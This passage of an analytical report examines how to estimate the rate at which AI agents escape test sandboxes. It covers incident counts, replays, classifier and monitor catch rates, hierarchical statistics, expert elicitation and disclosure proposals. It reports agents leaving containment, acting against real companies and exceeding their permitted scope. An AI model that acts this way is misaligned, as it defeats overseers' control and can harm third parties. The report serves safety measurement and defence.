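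The growth factor for hacking ability matters more for undiscovered paths than for open ones, where extra skill adds little. Anthropic reports that the agents in the July incidents used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. For an open path that hasn't been repaired, the upper bound of 1 in 7,600 is therefore arguably more reasonable than 1 in 1,100.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to take precautions that address both parts. To reduce the chance of an open path, they should verify the network configuration before every evaluation and have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. To reduce the chance of harmful action, they should confirm that each task is solvable and phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an agent may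 take a false claim about its environment as evidence that real systems are simulated.

Replays of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident suggest how much an explicit boundary can lower the failure rate. In Anthropic's tests, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time with the transcript unchanged, and 67% when researchers added a record showing that the company's website was years old. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the figure to 23%, mostly for actions that only read data. A more forceful note in the user's turn lowered it to zero.

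The effects of the two kinds of precaution multiply. If inspections closed nine in ten open paths and clearer boundaries cut harmful action by two-thirds, the failure rate would fall 30-fold. However, the replays began after the model had found the company, so they do not show how much a boundary stated at the start would help.

### From tests to ordinary use

The best-known attempt to extend the July figure to deployment is Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026). It multiplies the rate by a hypothetical ten million agent sessions a day:

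10,000,000 × 365 / 47,002 ≈ 77,656 escapes a year

The article estimates 77,655 escapes a year and, at $4.88 million per data breach, an annual cost of $379 billion. Because the estimate rests on a count of three, chance variation alone could put the number of escapes anywhere from about 16,000 to 227,000. The larger problem is that there is no evidence that the July rate applies to ordinary sessions.

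Other published counts show how arbitrary the result is. Anthropic's wider search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, which would give about 30 escapes a year if each transcript were a session. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of 43 runs, which would give 764 million escapes a year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the cyber safeguards were off. The average customer's session doesn't match those conditions or the ones behind the 1 in 47,002 figure.

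Deployments differ from cyber evaluations first in their tasks. Most customers want code, documents or data rather than an attack on a computer system. Anthropic argues that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce containment failures because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Agents also tried to leave their sandboxes in Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, but those tasks were impossible to complete within the sandbox, and nobody has published how often customers set tasks like that.

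Safeguards would also have changed the outcome. Anthropic ran three released models' cyber classifiers on the transcripts of its first three incidents, and all three classifiers triggered on the opening instructions. Even when researchers scored only the agent's actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns, and one flag is enough to end a session. An ordinary coding session might not trigger a cyber classifier, so the more relevant safeguard is auto mode, which checks each proposed action before it runs. It would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the incident involving the internal research model.

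Human approval is a less certain safeguard. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Most prompts are presumably harmless, so the approval rate for harmful actions may be lower, but these findings suggest that an analyst should not assume users would stop most harmful actions.

Finally, all three incidents came from one partner's test environments and one kind of misconfiguration, which Anthropic has since acted to prevent. Multiplying the incident rate by the number of future sessions assumes that the same mistake recurs in proportion to use, but a customer who starts more sessions on a laptop is not exposed to a fault in the partner's test environments.

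The $379 billion cost figure also assumes that every escape causes harm. Srivastava and Sah write expected loss as the probability of failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm. Live in the Future effectively sets the second term to 1, so that every escape costs as much as an average breach. If only one escape in ten caused that much harm and the rest caused none, the figure would fall to $38 billion. Srivastava and Sah argue that the probability of harm depends on how quickly operators can detect and stop a failure, which a company can measure on its own systems.

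Live in the Future acknowledges that the July rate came from adversarial tests and an operational mistake, and that nobody has measured the rate for ordinary work. If the rate for ordinary work were 100 times lower than the July rate, the article's scenario with 100,000 sessions a day would produce about eight escapes a year instead of 777. The article also notes that OpenAI's agents escaped without a misconfiguration. It makes two other errors that partly offset its overstatement. It treats the three incidents as three sessions, when there were six, and it describes the 141,006 runs as every such exercise that year, when the review missed some.

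Its argument about scale is sound. With ten million sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 100 million would still produce 36 or 37 escapes a year. To expect fewer than one, a developer would need a rate below 1 in 3.65 billion. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 11 billion sessions without an escape.

A more defensible deployment estimate would multiply three quantities: the share of sessions in which an agent encounters a weakness it could exploit, the chance that it misuses the weakness, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The newest models' misuse rate in Siren was roughly 1%, although its scenarios are designed to tempt the agent. At that rate, with ten million sessions a day and safeguards that miss one misuse in ten, there would be about 37 failures a year if one session in 100,000 offered a weakness, and 3,650 if one in 1,000 did. No public data favour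 either figure for how often sessions offer a weakness.

### Whether anyone can state a rate

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, reviewed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's first three incidents, and concluded that the evidence "does not yield an incident frequency, an escape probability", or a way to compare the safety of models. The two records describe different environments and different routes out. Both came from organisations involved in the incidents while investigations were still under way, so Siddik labels every factual claim in them preliminary. BTW Media makes a narrower objection to the July figure, which is that a percentage with many decimal places would be falsely precise because the 141,006 runs differ in model, benchmark, configuration and date.

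Later findings support this caution. Within three months, Anthropic had found a fourth incident outside the original search and withdrawn its first explanation of what the models believed. An analyst who published 1 in 47,002 in July as a property of Claude would have misdescribed the number.

But the objection is weaker for tests than for deployment. At least six of the 141,006 reviewed runs failed, which is relevant to another laboratory that uses similar environments and has not checked them. Even if all six count as a single event, the lower end of the exact interval is about 1 in 5.6 million, so a claim that such unchecked tests fail less than once in ten million runs would conflict with the record. An evaluator also cannot avoid the question by declining to give a number, because starting a campaign means accepting some level of risk.

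A wide range for the probability per evaluation is therefore justified, as long as it is limited to a stated kind of test. Siddik's conclusion still holds for deployment. The public record has no count of failures with a matching count of ordinary sessions, and a calculation based on cyber tests cannot supply one.

### Pooling evidence across laboratories and tasks

No single laboratory is likely to have enough failures for a precise estimate. The hierarchical model suggested earlier for generations of AI models can also treat each laboratory as a group and estimate the common distribution from all the laboratories together.

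If that distribution is a gamma distribution, the estimate for a laboratory with *x* failures in *n* runs is the familiar posterior mean, except that *a* and *b* now come from the data:

(a + x) / (b + n)

Here is an invented example with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 5,000, which gives an average rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Laboratory | Failures and runs | Estimate from its own data | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
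| A | 0 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 12,000 |
| B | 4 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| C | 0 in 50,000 | 0 | 1 in 110,000 |

Laboratories A and C both have clean records, but A has too few runs for its estimate to move far from the average. Statisticians call this use of other laboratories' data "borrowing strength". A full analysis would also allow for uncertainty in *a* and *b*, which is large when there are few laboratories.

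The same approach can cover models and task types if the analyst gives each laboratory, model and task type its own adjustment to the log-odds of failure. The analyst can then estimate the probability of failure for a combination that nobody has tested. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents operate through different interfaces to a network, describes a planned analysis of this kind for measures such as cost and the time taken to reach a safe state, with tasks and models as the groups. For the probability of damage, the plan is instead to calculate a separate interval for each setting, using a few hundred runs per setting to support a claim that the probability is below 1%.

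To cover containment failures, the model would need at least two additions. It should include suppliers as a level, since Irregular's environments account for half of the evaluation incidents in Bouke's audit and laboratories that share a supplier are not independent. It should also let the effect of a task vary between AI models, since some of them ranked very differently in Anthropic's coding simulations than in its hacking simulations.

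Pooling cannot make up for a category with no data. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have published even a rough count of runs alongside their failures, and none of those counts comes from ordinary deployment. A hierarchical model could still produce a deployment rate, but the estimate would depend mostly on the analyst's assumption about how much task types differ.

### Structured expert judgement

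When data are missing, analysts can ask experts, but experts are often too confident. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests the experts before using their estimates. Each expert answers both the questions of interest and calibration questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

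If an expert's uncertainty is realistic, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest figure, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the highest figure, and 5% above that. In the model, an expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability of a mismatch with these percentages at least as large as the one observed, if the expert's percentiles were right. With 20 questions, an expert scores 1 if the true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 into the four ranges. The score drops to about 0.0001 if they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, because half of them are then below the lowest figure or above the highest, where only 10% should be.

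A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, so an expert cannot do well just by giving very wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight and can exclude experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the remaining probability distributions.

The method has a reasonable record. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies. They set weights using 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 of the 33 studies because they produced narrower ranges. The resulting combined forecasts were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but less statistically accurate on the held-out questions.

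Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) later analysed data from 530 experts and 580 calibration questions in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*. Performance weighting improved point forecasts by 65% compared with averaging the experts' medians. Averaging their full distributions with equal weights improved the forecasts by 46%, which means much of the benefit came from asking experts for their uncertainty.

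For containment, a panel could estimate how many test environments have an undiscovered path out, or how often customers set impossible tasks. Unpublished audit results, such as the number of misconfigured sandboxes in a newly inspected batch, would make good calibration questions. Questions about general AI progress would be less suitable, because someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may know little about network faults.

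An expert who is well calibrated on quantities of a few percent may still misjudge a rate of one in a million, so it is safer to ask about each part of the chain than about the final probability. The experts would also know the same handful of incidents, and many would work for the companies involved, so the whole panel could make the same error. Weighting can reduce the influence of an overconfident expert, but it cannot remove a shared error.

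### What a disclosure would need to contain

Better statistics would help less than a few more published counts. Siddik recommends that evaluators list and test every outbound route before a run, record which targets are permitted, and preserve network logs and transcripts. If developers published totals from those records, outsiders could estimate most of the missing quantities:

| What to publish | What it would help estimate |
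|---|---|
| Number of environments inspected, and number found open | Probability that a path is open |
| Runs in open environments, by model version, task type and month | Probability of harmful action, and its trend |
| Out-of-scope attempts, both blocked and successful, and safe stops | Attempt probability and boundary yield |
| Share of transcripts reviewed, and results on planted cases | Detection probability |
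| Failures grouped by cause, target and supplier | Number of independent failures |
| Dates of each failure, discovery and repair | Change over time and reporting delay |
| Whether safeguards were on, and what they blocked | Difference between testing and deployment |

Current disclosures often omit basic outcomes. Bouke found that five of the 22 incident reports leave out whether the agent stopped safely or carried on. Monitoring results are also incomplete. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and later filters discard a third of the flagged ones, the detection probability is 60%.

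Some of these figures would narrow the combined estimate more than others. If reviewers planted 59 test cases and the search found them all, the minimum recall would rise from 47% to 95%, and the estimate's range would shrink from a factor of 200 to about 100. Monthly counts that settled the trend would shrink the range from a factor of 200 to about 30. Knowing the number of runs with a live connection would let an evaluator apply the estimate to a particular environment instead of an unknown mixture, but it would not reduce the chance variation in three incidents.

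To estimate the failure rate in deployment, a developer would have to review a random sample of ordinary sessions and publish the sample size, the number of failures found and the share of failures the review would catch. If a review that would catch every failure found none in three million sessions, the rate would be below 1 in a million with 95% confidence. At ten million sessions a day, that would still allow up to 3,650 failures a year.
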